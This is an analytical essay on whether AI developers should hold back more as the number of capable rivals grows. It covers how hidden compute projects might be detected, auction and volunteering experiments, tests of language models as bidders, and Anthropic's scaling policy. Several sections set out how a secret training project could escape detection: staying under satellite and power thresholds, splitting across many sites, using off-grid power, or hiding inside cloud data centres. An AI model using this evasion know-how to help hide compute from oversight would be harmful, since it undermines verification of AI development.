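Far more chips are in places that nobody has mapped. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, at 86 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, had only an earlier version, which covered 15%. The share rose so quickly because Epoch AI expanded its research. Much of the remaining 56% is therefore probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not reached yet, rather than deliberately hidden.

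The map is also more likely to include sites that someone has already mentioned. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts among the sources from which its researchers first learn of data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

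Data centres for frontier AI are easy to notice. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any known AI data centre, equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips. Its computing equipment has 946 megawatts (MW) of power. At the same efficiency, a hidden fleet equivalent to 600,000 H100s would need about 510 MW.

A Chinese project using Chinese chips would need more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or about two and a half times as much power for each unit of computing. At that rate, 600,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1,260 MW, more than any AI data centre in Epoch AI's database has today. Export controls on chips therefore also make detection easier, as long as the controls work.

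A state could avoid drawing power from the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred MW. But the people who built and ran the site would still know about it, and Reuters learned about the Shenzhen machine from people. The 2025 report rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible sources of information.

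Developers can also hide a project inside a publicly known data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not who uses them, and satellite images don't show what a computer is working on. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the number of these that Chinese customers rent is unknown because the companies do not publish it and apparently do not give it to the American government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

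A data center owner would know if a tenant had hundreds of thousands of chips there. But a rival developer deciding whether to train a model needs to know how many capable actors there are, and it has no access to the owner's customer list.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers have studied smuggling more closely than other secret ways of getting chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

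Known allegations of chip smuggling to China involve the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Most of that comes from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing processors are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

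To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80%. (A note to the report gives 60% as the upper end.) Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI used the detection rates it cites for tax evasion and corporate fraud, 25% and 33%, as a guide. It made a second estimate from the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

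Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 started from that figure, and Epoch AI's second method draws on it. Customs records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone.

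A secret project with all the smuggled chips would be about as large as SpaceXAI, but there is little sign that one project has them all. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, another mentioned an order of 2,000, and Epoch AI assumes that dozens of dealers were active. This pattern fits many modest buyers better than a single giant one. China had the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so a secret project of SpaceXAI's size would have needed a third of them.

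Smuggling could more easily help someone follow a few months behind. The chips in the Supermicro case alone would be enough for a serious developer. Some may have gone to known Chinese companies, which would then be more capable than they look, and others to organisations that nobody is counting.

### How the signals weaken

A smaller project is harder to find, and falling costs make projects smaller. The number of chips a training run needs is

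chips = C / (f × u × t)

where C is the run's total computing in FLOP, f is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If it achieves 40% of this for 90 days, it contributes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The last column of the table uses these assumptions, and the other columns draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

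| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Largest 90-day run |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large site with its own cooling plant | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

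The clearest sign of a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is unusually heavy cooling for a building its size. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with a tenth as many chips would not need cooling towers, so this sign would be absent.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites than this program is.

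Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. An inspector looking for one small secret site would have to rule out the others.

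These limits already matter. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which draw only 3 or 4 MW. A patient developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a year on 10,000 H100s, about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. Experiments would require more compute, but the developer could run them elsewhere.

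The power needed for a fixed capability falls for two reasons. Better methods reduce the required computing by a factor of g each year, and the computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A project that needs 130 MW today would therefore need 10 MW in about 1.6 years if g is 3, and in about 1.1 years if g is 6. The project would need the newer chips to benefit from both improvements.

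Someone hiding a project could also divide it among several sites, though slower communication between them would make the work somewhat less efficient. Suppose one large site has a 90% chance of discovery. Ten sites a tenth of the size are safer only if each has less than a 21% chance of discovery, because finding any one of them reveals the project. With a hundred sites, each must have less than a 2.3% chance. Dividing the project therefore helps most when the sites become small enough to pass for ordinary buildings.

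All this assumes that nobody disguises the site. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They do not estimate the probability of detection. These signals are also of little use for finding a project that has stolen a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

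### What earlier counts got wrong

The history of nuclear and biological weapons partly shows how well people estimate the number of hidden rivals. Joseph Rotblat was right in 1939 that other physicists could make his discovery about uranium fission, since the experiment was cheap enough for any good nuclear physics laboratory. His fear of a German bomb was exaggerated, but it led him to confide in colleagues, which set off Britain's own project, as Bostrom et al. recount.

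Germany had excellent physicists but never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Rotblat was therefore right about how many people could take a step that needed few resources, but wrong about who could take one that needed a large industrial effort. He had also treated a country with the talent to start a project as if it were close to finishing one. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, after coming to think he had underestimated how likely the United States was to use the weapon offensively.

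President Kennedy made a similar mistake about the future. In 1963 he said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He was arguing for a treaty to ban tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. By 1975 six states had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without saying so. South Africa also built nuclear weapons in secret, and admitted it only in 1993, after dismantling them. Foreign governments had suspected both countries for years, so neither was a complete surprise.

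Estimates of a single country's nuclear programme have been wrong in both directions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's programme was much more advanced than Western governments had thought. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people. They understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Much of the work took place in institutes that also had civilian purposes, and a weapons factory looks much like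 a vaccine factory from the outside.

Training a new frontier model is more like building the bomb, because it needs a huge site and rare equipment from a few suppliers. A project that needs only a few thousand chips is more like the Soviet laboratories, because an ordinary business could own the same equipment.

The nuclear record may also make AI look easier to monitor than it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits international inspectors, with help from national satellites and signals intelligence, for keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. AI has no such inspectors, and companies have bought AI chips in large numbers for ordinary business. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so a hidden developer that wants to keep up has to go on buying them.

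### A range for the hidden actors

Unlike everyone else, a hidden actor knows to include itself in the count, so it could defer to the visible developers, as the newcomers did to the five leaders in the earlier example. The visible developers' rule would then still be correct, even though they had miscounted.

But a state that hides a project usually wants an advantage over others, so a visible developer should not count on it to hold back. If every developer's test is 75% accurate, five visible developers follow the right rule for five, and a hidden sixth acts on every favourable result, the chance of wrongful action rises from 43% to 57%.

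A reasonable estimate is that no hidden actor is training a new frontier model, with roughly an 8% chance that one is. This judgment assumes a 30% chance that such a project exists, before counting any evidence from searches, and an 80% chance that chip sales, satellite images or staff leaks would have exposed it by now. Two or more hidden projects seem very unlikely because there are hardly enough untraced chips.

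It seems likely that one or two hidden actors could match today's frontier within about nine months, with a range from zero to four. The candidates are private laboratories that publish little, a Chinese company or state project with smuggled or rented chips, and perhaps another government. The estimate assumes an expectation of three such actors before looking, each with an even chance of exposure. It is also a judgment and rests on weaker evidence. It could be far too low if a leaked training method or stolen model helped many organisations at once.

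Two hidden actors would raise the count for this step from about ten to twelve. In the two-signal model, each developer should then act on 18% of its favourable results instead of 22%. If all twelve believed that there were ten, the chance of wrongful action would be 49% instead of 43%. The visible count is also uncertain, ranging from 7 to 15, and the share of favourable results that each developer should act on falls from 31% with 7 developers to 15% with 15. For now, a developer would probably improve its count more by working out which visible organisations are capable than by searching for hidden ones.

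## Do people adjust to the number of rivals in practice?

A better estimate of the number of capable actors helps a developer only if it becomes more cautious when the number is higher. The closest evidence on whether people do this comes from auctions and juries. Bidders and jurors both have to work out what it would mean if their own choice decided the result, and the answer depends on how many other people are involved. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because bidders want a private profit and bear most of the losses from their own mistakes.

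Thaler (1988) separates two errors that bidders can make when a good is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. They may not realise that winning suggests the good is worth less than they estimated, or they may realise this but underestimate how much to lower their bids because of their rivals. A developer could likewise ignore the number of rivals, or consider it but adjust by the wrong amount.

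### Bidding higher against more rivals

In 1983 Bazerman and Samuelson asked MBA students, in groups of 4 to 26, to bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess of a jar's value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 too much, because each jar went to the highest bidder. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001), a survey of such experiments, reports that the number of bidders had no significant effect on individual bids.

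Those students had no practice. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) tested people who had already taken part in at least one similar experiment. In each auction, the experimenters drew the item's value at random and gave each bidder a private signal of it. The signal could be too high or too low by any amount up to a known limit, ε, with all errors equally likely. The highest bidder paid their own bid and earned the difference between the value and the bid. Everyone then saw all the bids, all the signals and the true value. Bidders started with some cash and had to stop if they ran out.

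With n bidders, the highest signal is too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If ε is $30, that is $18 with four bidders and $22.50 with seven. A winner who takes off less than that amount loses money on average.

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit predicted for rational bidders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
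| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

Profits fell by $4.86 in larger groups, more than the $2.66 that theory predicted. The bidders had raised their bids when they faced more rivals.

In this type of auction, bidders have reason to bid less when there are more rivals, because winning is then stronger evidence that they overestimated the item's value. They also have reason to bid more, because a low bid is less likely to win. In Kagel and Levin's design, the two reasons almost cancel out. If ε is $30, the best bid is usually about $30 below the signal, whether there are four bidders or seven. With four, $18 of that corrects for the expected overestimate and $12 is profit margin. With seven, the split is $22.50 and $7.50. The experienced bidders responded to the added competition but not to the larger expected overestimate.

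Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995), in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior*, used auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In these auctions, having more rivals is a reason to bid less and never a reason to bid more, but the bidders did not lower their bids. These auctions are the better comparison for a developer facing the unilateralist's curse, since a developer that cares only about the common good has no competitive reason to be bolder when it has more rivals.

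The same people who made money in small groups lost it in larger ones. Kagel and Levin conclude in their survey that these people had learned what worked in one situation, not the principle behind it. AI developers could make a similar mistake as AI spreads. Suppose developers in the two-signal model, with tests that are right 75% of the time, learn the right amount of caution when there are four of them and keep to it when there are seven. They would take a harmful step 63% of the time, compared with 43% if they used the right amount of caution for seven.

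Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that the bidders could lose no more than their cash, so bold bids might have been a sensible gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the bidders had enough cash to make the gamble a bad one. The gamble is also worse in larger groups, where people bid most boldly. Lind and Plott found much the same behaviour among participants who had agreed to work off any losses by photocopying and running errands. The objection may still apply to AI companies, which cannot lose more than they are worth however much harm a model does. That would make them bolder even if they understood the winner's curse.

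Bidders did better when they could see evidence of their rivals' doubts instead of having to imagine them. In some auctions, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal any bidder had received. In groups of six or seven, rational bidders would then have paid the seller $1.78 more per auction. The actual bidders paid $1.79 less, apparently because the most optimistic ones lowered their estimates after hearing it. Beginners also overpay less when the price rises openly and they can watch others drop out. So developers may find it easier to take account of a rival's restraint when the rival has publicly declined a step than when they can only guess at it.

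### What oil and construction firms could learn

Even firms that bid for a living may not adjust enough to the number of rivals. In 1971, the petroleum engineers who first described the winner's curse said that oil companies had earned poor returns on American offshore leases "year after year". Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau later found that winners in early sales lost money on average when seven or more firms bid.

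That looks like the pattern in the laboratory, but according to Kagel and Levin's survey, these researchers preferred a different explanation. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so firms would have expected about that many. A firm that corrected perfectly for the number of rivals it expected could still have overpaid whenever more turned up. We can't tell from the losses alone whether the firms ignored the number of rivals or misjudged it.

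Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) later also studied federal lease auctions, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes the firms' behaviour in that study as impressively rational.

In auctions for public contracts, the lowest bid wins, so a firm that corrects for the winner's curse should ask for more money when it has more rivals. Hong and colleagues found that in a large subset of New Jersey's procurement auctions, the median cost to the state rose as competition increased. This rise alone does not prove that firms made the correction. De Silva, Jeitschko and Kosmopoulou (2009), in *Entry and Bidding in Common and Private Value Auctions*, study construction firms that pay to prepare a bid before they know how many others will compete, or who they are. In their model, more potential bidders can raise the buyer's cost even if each firm knows its own costs and has nothing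 to learn from its rivals' bids. Hong and colleagues allowed for both private and common costs in their estimates, which makes their result more convincing evidence of the correction than the rise in cost alone.

An oil company that wins a lease drills and finds out how much oil is there. After many leases, it knows how large its errors tend to be and can correct its next bid, as the textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* explains. Firms that never learn also go out of business. In laboratory auctions, Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) found in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* that bidders made money on average only after they had gained experience and the worst of them had gone bankrupt. Even then, they earned far less than theory predicted.

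A developer considering an unprecedented training run has no such record. If it holds back, it may never find out whether the run would have been harmful. If it goes ahead and the result is a disaster, it learns this too late, and others are harmed too. Ordinary releases do provide feedback, and developers have probably learned from them how often their safety tests give misleading results.

However, that experience might not carry over to a new kind of decision. Professional bidders from the construction industry also suffered from the winner's curse in a laboratory auction, so whatever had kept them in business evidently did not help them there.

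### Juries and volunteers

Jurors are in some ways closer to the developers in the model, because they share a goal. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence should therefore sometimes vote guilty, just as a developer with a favourable test should sometimes hold back. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in the laboratory. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reports that individuals did take this into account, even though it isn't obvious, but that the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. So people can reason as if their own choice will decide the outcome, at least in a small, clearly defined group.

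Research on volunteering directly tests whether people respond to group size. In the standard game, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but whoever volunteers gives something up. Each person should be less willing to volunteer in a larger group, because someone else is more likely to do it. Under the correction for the unilateralist's curse, each person should also act less often as the group grows, but for a different reason, since nobody in the volunteering game doubts that volunteering is good.

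Most earlier experiments found that people volunteer less in larger groups. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, found no such effect among more than 2,000 online workers. The workers first rated comments from an internet forum for pay. The researchers then told them that everyone in their team would receive €0.90 if at least one member rated another batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In the simplest version of the theory, in which volunteering takes the same known effort for everyone, a rate of 53% in teams of 3 would fall to about 5% in teams of 30 and 0.5% in teams of 300.

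The workers did respond to some incentives. They volunteered less when extra work brought no bonus, and more when the bonus depended only on their own choice. They responded to whether other people were involved, but not to how many. Those who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, perhaps because they did not want to look selfish.

### When people do not know the number

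*Volunteering under population uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2018) reports another experiment, which kept the average group size at three and varied how certain participants were of the actual size. According to the 2017 preprint, some participants knew their group had three people. Others knew only that it had two, three or four, or one, three or five, with each size equally likely. A successful group earned €10 per person, and volunteering cost €4 or €5.

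People volunteered more when they did not know the group's size. Theory predicts this, because volunteering matters most to someone who turns out to be alone. At the lower cost, the predicted rate rises from 36% when people know the size to 58% when it could be one, three or five. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of five or twenty developers.

The participants may not have reasoned this way. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that people may also be pessimistic about how many others there are, which would make them volunteer more often than theory recommends. A developer with the same pessimism would underestimate how many rivals it has. The groups were also very small, and participants who volunteered risked only the cost to themselves.

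In *Population Uncertainty in Voluntary Contributions of Public Goods*, Kim studied a game in which everyone can contribute but each extra contribution adds less than the one before. Theory predicts that people will contribute more when they do not know the size of the group, and participants in the experiment did so. In other games of this kind, uncertainty about group size has made people cooperate less or had no effect.

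Evidence from auctions with an unknown number of bidders is also mixed. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *Resolving Uncertainty about the Number of Bidders in Independent Private-Value Auctions*, found that sellers earned more when they concealed the number, as theory predicts. But fewer than half of the individual bids met the theory's strict requirements. Each bidder knew what the good was worth to them, so winning did not suggest that they had overestimated its value, as it does in the winner's curse. The experiment therefore tests how people deal with an unknown number of competitors, but not whether they would hold back because of what the others might know.

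People who adjust to the number of rivals can still overpay heavily if they get that number slightly wrong. On the website Swoopo, bidders paid a fee for every bid, whether or not they won. Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2010), in *Information Asymmetries in Pay-Per-Bid Auctions*, point out that nobody on the site could tell exactly how many others were taking part. In their simplest model, the site's expected revenue equals the value of the item if everyone knows the number. But if the item is worth a hundred times the fee, the winner pays nothing beyond the bid fees, and all the players think they have ten rivals when they have eleven, then by the model's formula the site would take in 58% more than the item is worth. The effect is so large because the players repeat the mistake after every bid. Swoopo did make large profits, but Byers and colleagues discuss several other possible reasons,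 and they do not show that its customers miscounted.

### Language models as bidders

Developers may ask AI models for advice on whether to take a step, so it matters whether the models make the correction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026) had models bid against copies of themselves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suffered badly from the winner's curse. When winners paid their own bids, they lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. No winner in the groups of seven made a profit.

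Larger losses alone do not prove that the models ignored the number of rivals. The highest of seven signals is further from the truth than the highest of four, so losses would grow even if nobody changed their bids. In the paper's common-value auctions, the good is worth between 20 and 29 and each signal is wrong by up to 20. A new calculation for those settings gives the winner's profit if every bidder always offers the same share of its signal, however many rivals it has. The shares, 76% and 80%, were chosen to fit the results.

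| Winner's average profit | 4 bidders | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Winner pays own bid: GPT-4o | −2.54 | −4.40 | −5.46 | −5.55 |
| Winner pays own bid: always offering 76% | −3.2 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −5.5 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid: GPT-4o | 1.30 | 0.07 | −2.82 | −2.83 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid: always offering 80% | 1.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

The match suggests that GPT-4o barely adjusted its bids to the number of rivals, even in the second type of auction, where more rivals are purely a reason to bid less. On the same settings, the average winning bid in the first type was about 30 with seven bidders, which is more than the good could be worth. This check is rough, because other ways of bidding could produce similar profits and because it assumes that the settings were the same in every auction.

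GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, did better. In sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew what the good was worth to it, its bids were within 1.4% of the theoretical ideal on average. When the good was worth the same to every bidder but none knew its value, GPT-5-mini's error was about 30% if the winner paid their own bid and 15% if the winner paid the second-highest bid, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini only with three bidders, so their results do not show whether it adjusts to a larger group. It is the newest model in the study but more than a year old, so current models could be better.

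These models were bidding for profit, not advising a company on a training run. Even so, a developer should not assume that a model's recommendation accounts for the other developers who could take the same step. It would be safer to ask the model how good the step looks on the evidence, then correct for an explicit count of those developers in a separate calculation. This matters more if rivals consult the same or similar models, because they might all leave out the correction.

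### Which mistake is more likely

When deciding whether to take a new and irreversible step, developers seem more likely to ignore the number of rivals, or to make the same allowance however many there are, than to consider the number carefully but miscount. The experienced bidders in the second-price auctions, the online workers and apparently GPT-4o all failed to adjust to the size of the group. The best evidence of people using the number well comes from oil companies with years of feedback. Miscounting is probably the more common mistake in decisions developers make often, such as routine releases.

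This judgment rests on indirect evidence. Developers have more time and expertise than students in a laboratory, and the jury experiment suggests that people sometimes make the right inference without years of practice. Bidders also tend to correct partly for the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin note in their survey that even bidders who lose money usually bid closer to the rational amount than to what they would bid if they ignored the curse completely.

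Ignoring the count is also a worse mistake than getting it wrong. In the earlier example of twenty developers, they take a harmful step 67% of the time if they all believe there are ten of them, but 99.7% of the time if they all follow only their own tests. Telling developers who ignore the count that there are twelve capable actors instead of ten would change nothing unless they also learned how to use the number. They might even become bolder, as did the bidders in Kagel and Levin's larger groups, who knew how many rivals they had.

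## Does a high count argue for restraint or for going first?

Some people think AI developers have good reason to become bolder as their rivals multiply, unlike the bidders who mistakenly bid more against more rivals. According to this replaceability argument, if several others can train a new frontier model, one of them probably will, so a developer that holds back loses its influence and prevents nothing. The correction for the unilateralist's curse also starts from the number of capable developers, but it calls for more restraint as that number grows.

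### Where the two arguments part

The correction can be set out like this:

1. Any of N capable actors can take the step alone.
2. The step is equally good or bad whoever takes it.
3. So one actor's choice matters only if all the others hold back.
4. If the others mean well and all hold back, that is evidence of harm, and it is stronger when there are more of them.
5. So an actor should be more cautious when N is higher.

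The replaceability argument has the same first premise:

1. Any of N capable actors can take the step alone.
2. The higher N is, the more likely somebody else is to take the step, whatever this actor does.
3. If somebody else takes it, holding back does not prevent the harm.
4. It matters who takes the step, and this actor would do it more safely than the others.
5. So an actor should be more willing to go first when N is higher.

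The correction covers the case in which the other developers hold back. It can leave out the case in which another developer acts, because it assumes that the outcome is the same whoever acts. The replaceability argument covers this second case, and it depends on the claim that the developer going first is safer than the others, since otherwise going first would gain nothing. A developer doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to weigh both.

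### If someone else may do it anyway

Let h be the chance that some other actor takes the step whatever this developer does. Suppose the developer has applied the correction and thinks the step is harmful. The harm is D if the developer takes the step and R if a rival does. Suppose also that only the first actor to take the step does any harm, as when someone publishes a dangerous secret. Going ahead then costs D, and holding back costs hR on average, so the developer should hold back if

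D > hR

If D and R are both 100, holding back saves 100 × (1 − h), which is 50 when h is 0.5 and 10 when h is 0.9. A high h makes restraint less useful but never makes going ahead the less harmful choice. It can still change the decision if restraint has drawbacks of its own. For example, if holding back means giving up safety research worth 20 on the same scale, the developer should hold back when h is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9.

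Going first reduces the harm only if the developer's version is sufficiently less harmful than a rival's. It must be more than 10% less harmful at h = 0.9, and more than 50% less harmful at h = 0.5.

Training a model is different from publishing a secret, because Google doesn't cancel a training run when Anthropic finishes one. Let d be the chance that going first stops a rival that would otherwise have acted. If the harms of the two models add up, the expected harm is D + h(1 − d)R from going ahead and hR from holding back. Going first is then better only if D is less than hdR. The table gives hdR, the reduction in expected harm from a rival, which D must exceed for holding back to be better.

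| Chance that a rival acts (h) | Going first always stops the rival | Stops it half the time | Stops it a fifth of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 80% |

If one developer going first never stops others from acting, a developer that holds back prevents all the harm it would have caused, even if others are certain to act. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a much better argument for revealing a secret, which would come out regardless, than for starting a training run, which can add harm of its own.

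A carefully built model might make rivals' models less dangerous, and the formula leaves out this benefit of going ahead. Amodei expects such models to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he's right, going ahead lowers R even when it doesn't stop any other developer.

For training a new frontier model, h is probably close to 1 at the moment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its own next training run. (Anthropic hadn't yet announced the delay, so this doesn't show how a rival responds to restraint that it knows about.)

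### Hidden actors as an excuse

The value of h is less clear for a step that developers still hesitate to take, such as letting a model build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei calls that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". If m other actors would each take the step with probability p, independently of one another, then

h = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.1, h is 34% for four others, 61% for nine and 86% for nineteen.

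Hidden actors raise h only slightly for the most expensive steps. Suppose there is an 8% chance, as estimated earlier, that a hidden project with the resources to train a new frontier model exists, and that any such project would certainly take the step. With four visible rivals, h rises from 34% to 40%. It would reach 90% only if a developer were about 85% sure that such a project exists and will act. Hidden actors matter more for cheaper steps. With nine visible rivals, adding two hidden ones that each have a 50% chance of acting raises h from 61% to 90%.

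But a hidden rival is also hard to stop by going first. It may have taken the step already, and a state seeking a military advantage is unlikely to give up because an American company got there first. If each developer that takes the step adds to the total harm, a rival that would take it anyway adds nothing to the case for going first.

A developer that wants to go ahead has a motive to believe in hidden rivals, and nobody can prove that they don't exist. One check is whether it uses the same count when weighing the case for restraint as it does when arguing for going first. By the earlier calculations, a developer that believes in twenty capable actors instead of five should be about a quarter as willing to act on a favourable result. It can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the extra rivals are reckless, in which case their restraint would not have been evidence about safety.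 This is sometimes true of secret military programmes, but the developer then needs evidence that the programme is reckless as well as evidence that it exists.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to developers who believe their own version would be safer, because the one that goes first is likely to be the one that most overestimates its own care. Suppose five developers are equally safe, but each estimates its safety advantage with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 20 percentage points. If each goes first when it thinks it is more than 10 percentage points safer, each has a 31% chance of deciding to go first, and there is an 84% chance that at least one does.

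### What developers' policies assume about rivals

The fullest published use of this reasoning is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk that took effect in February. Under the previous version, Anthropic had committed to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points to another reason for the change. Reaching a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had done so.

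In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary under two conditions. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models or are about to can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections.

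A single hidden competitor, or a reasonable suspicion of one, could release Anthropic from either promise. The policy does not specify whether being 92% sure that no hidden frontier project exists would be clear enough. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. For now, hidden rivals make no difference because several visible ones are only months behind. They would become important if Anthropic pulled far ahead of every rival it could see.

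The promises also don't cover the case between the two conditions, where Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals haven't shown that they are safe. Anthropic has since tried to soften this by saying in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Its six-week training delay in November, when it had no clear lead, suggests that it meant this.

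Anthropic may also justify going ahead with a "marginal risk analysis", which takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable assumes that h is close to 1. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must describe what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Having to describe what it knows makes it harder for Anthropic to cite invented rivals, though the public may see only a redacted version.

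People disagree about how much the February rewrite changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. A commenter replies that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is still a massive change. The commenter seems right, partly because rivals estimate h too, and a developer that promises to stop whatever others do gives them less reason to think that somebody will act anyway.

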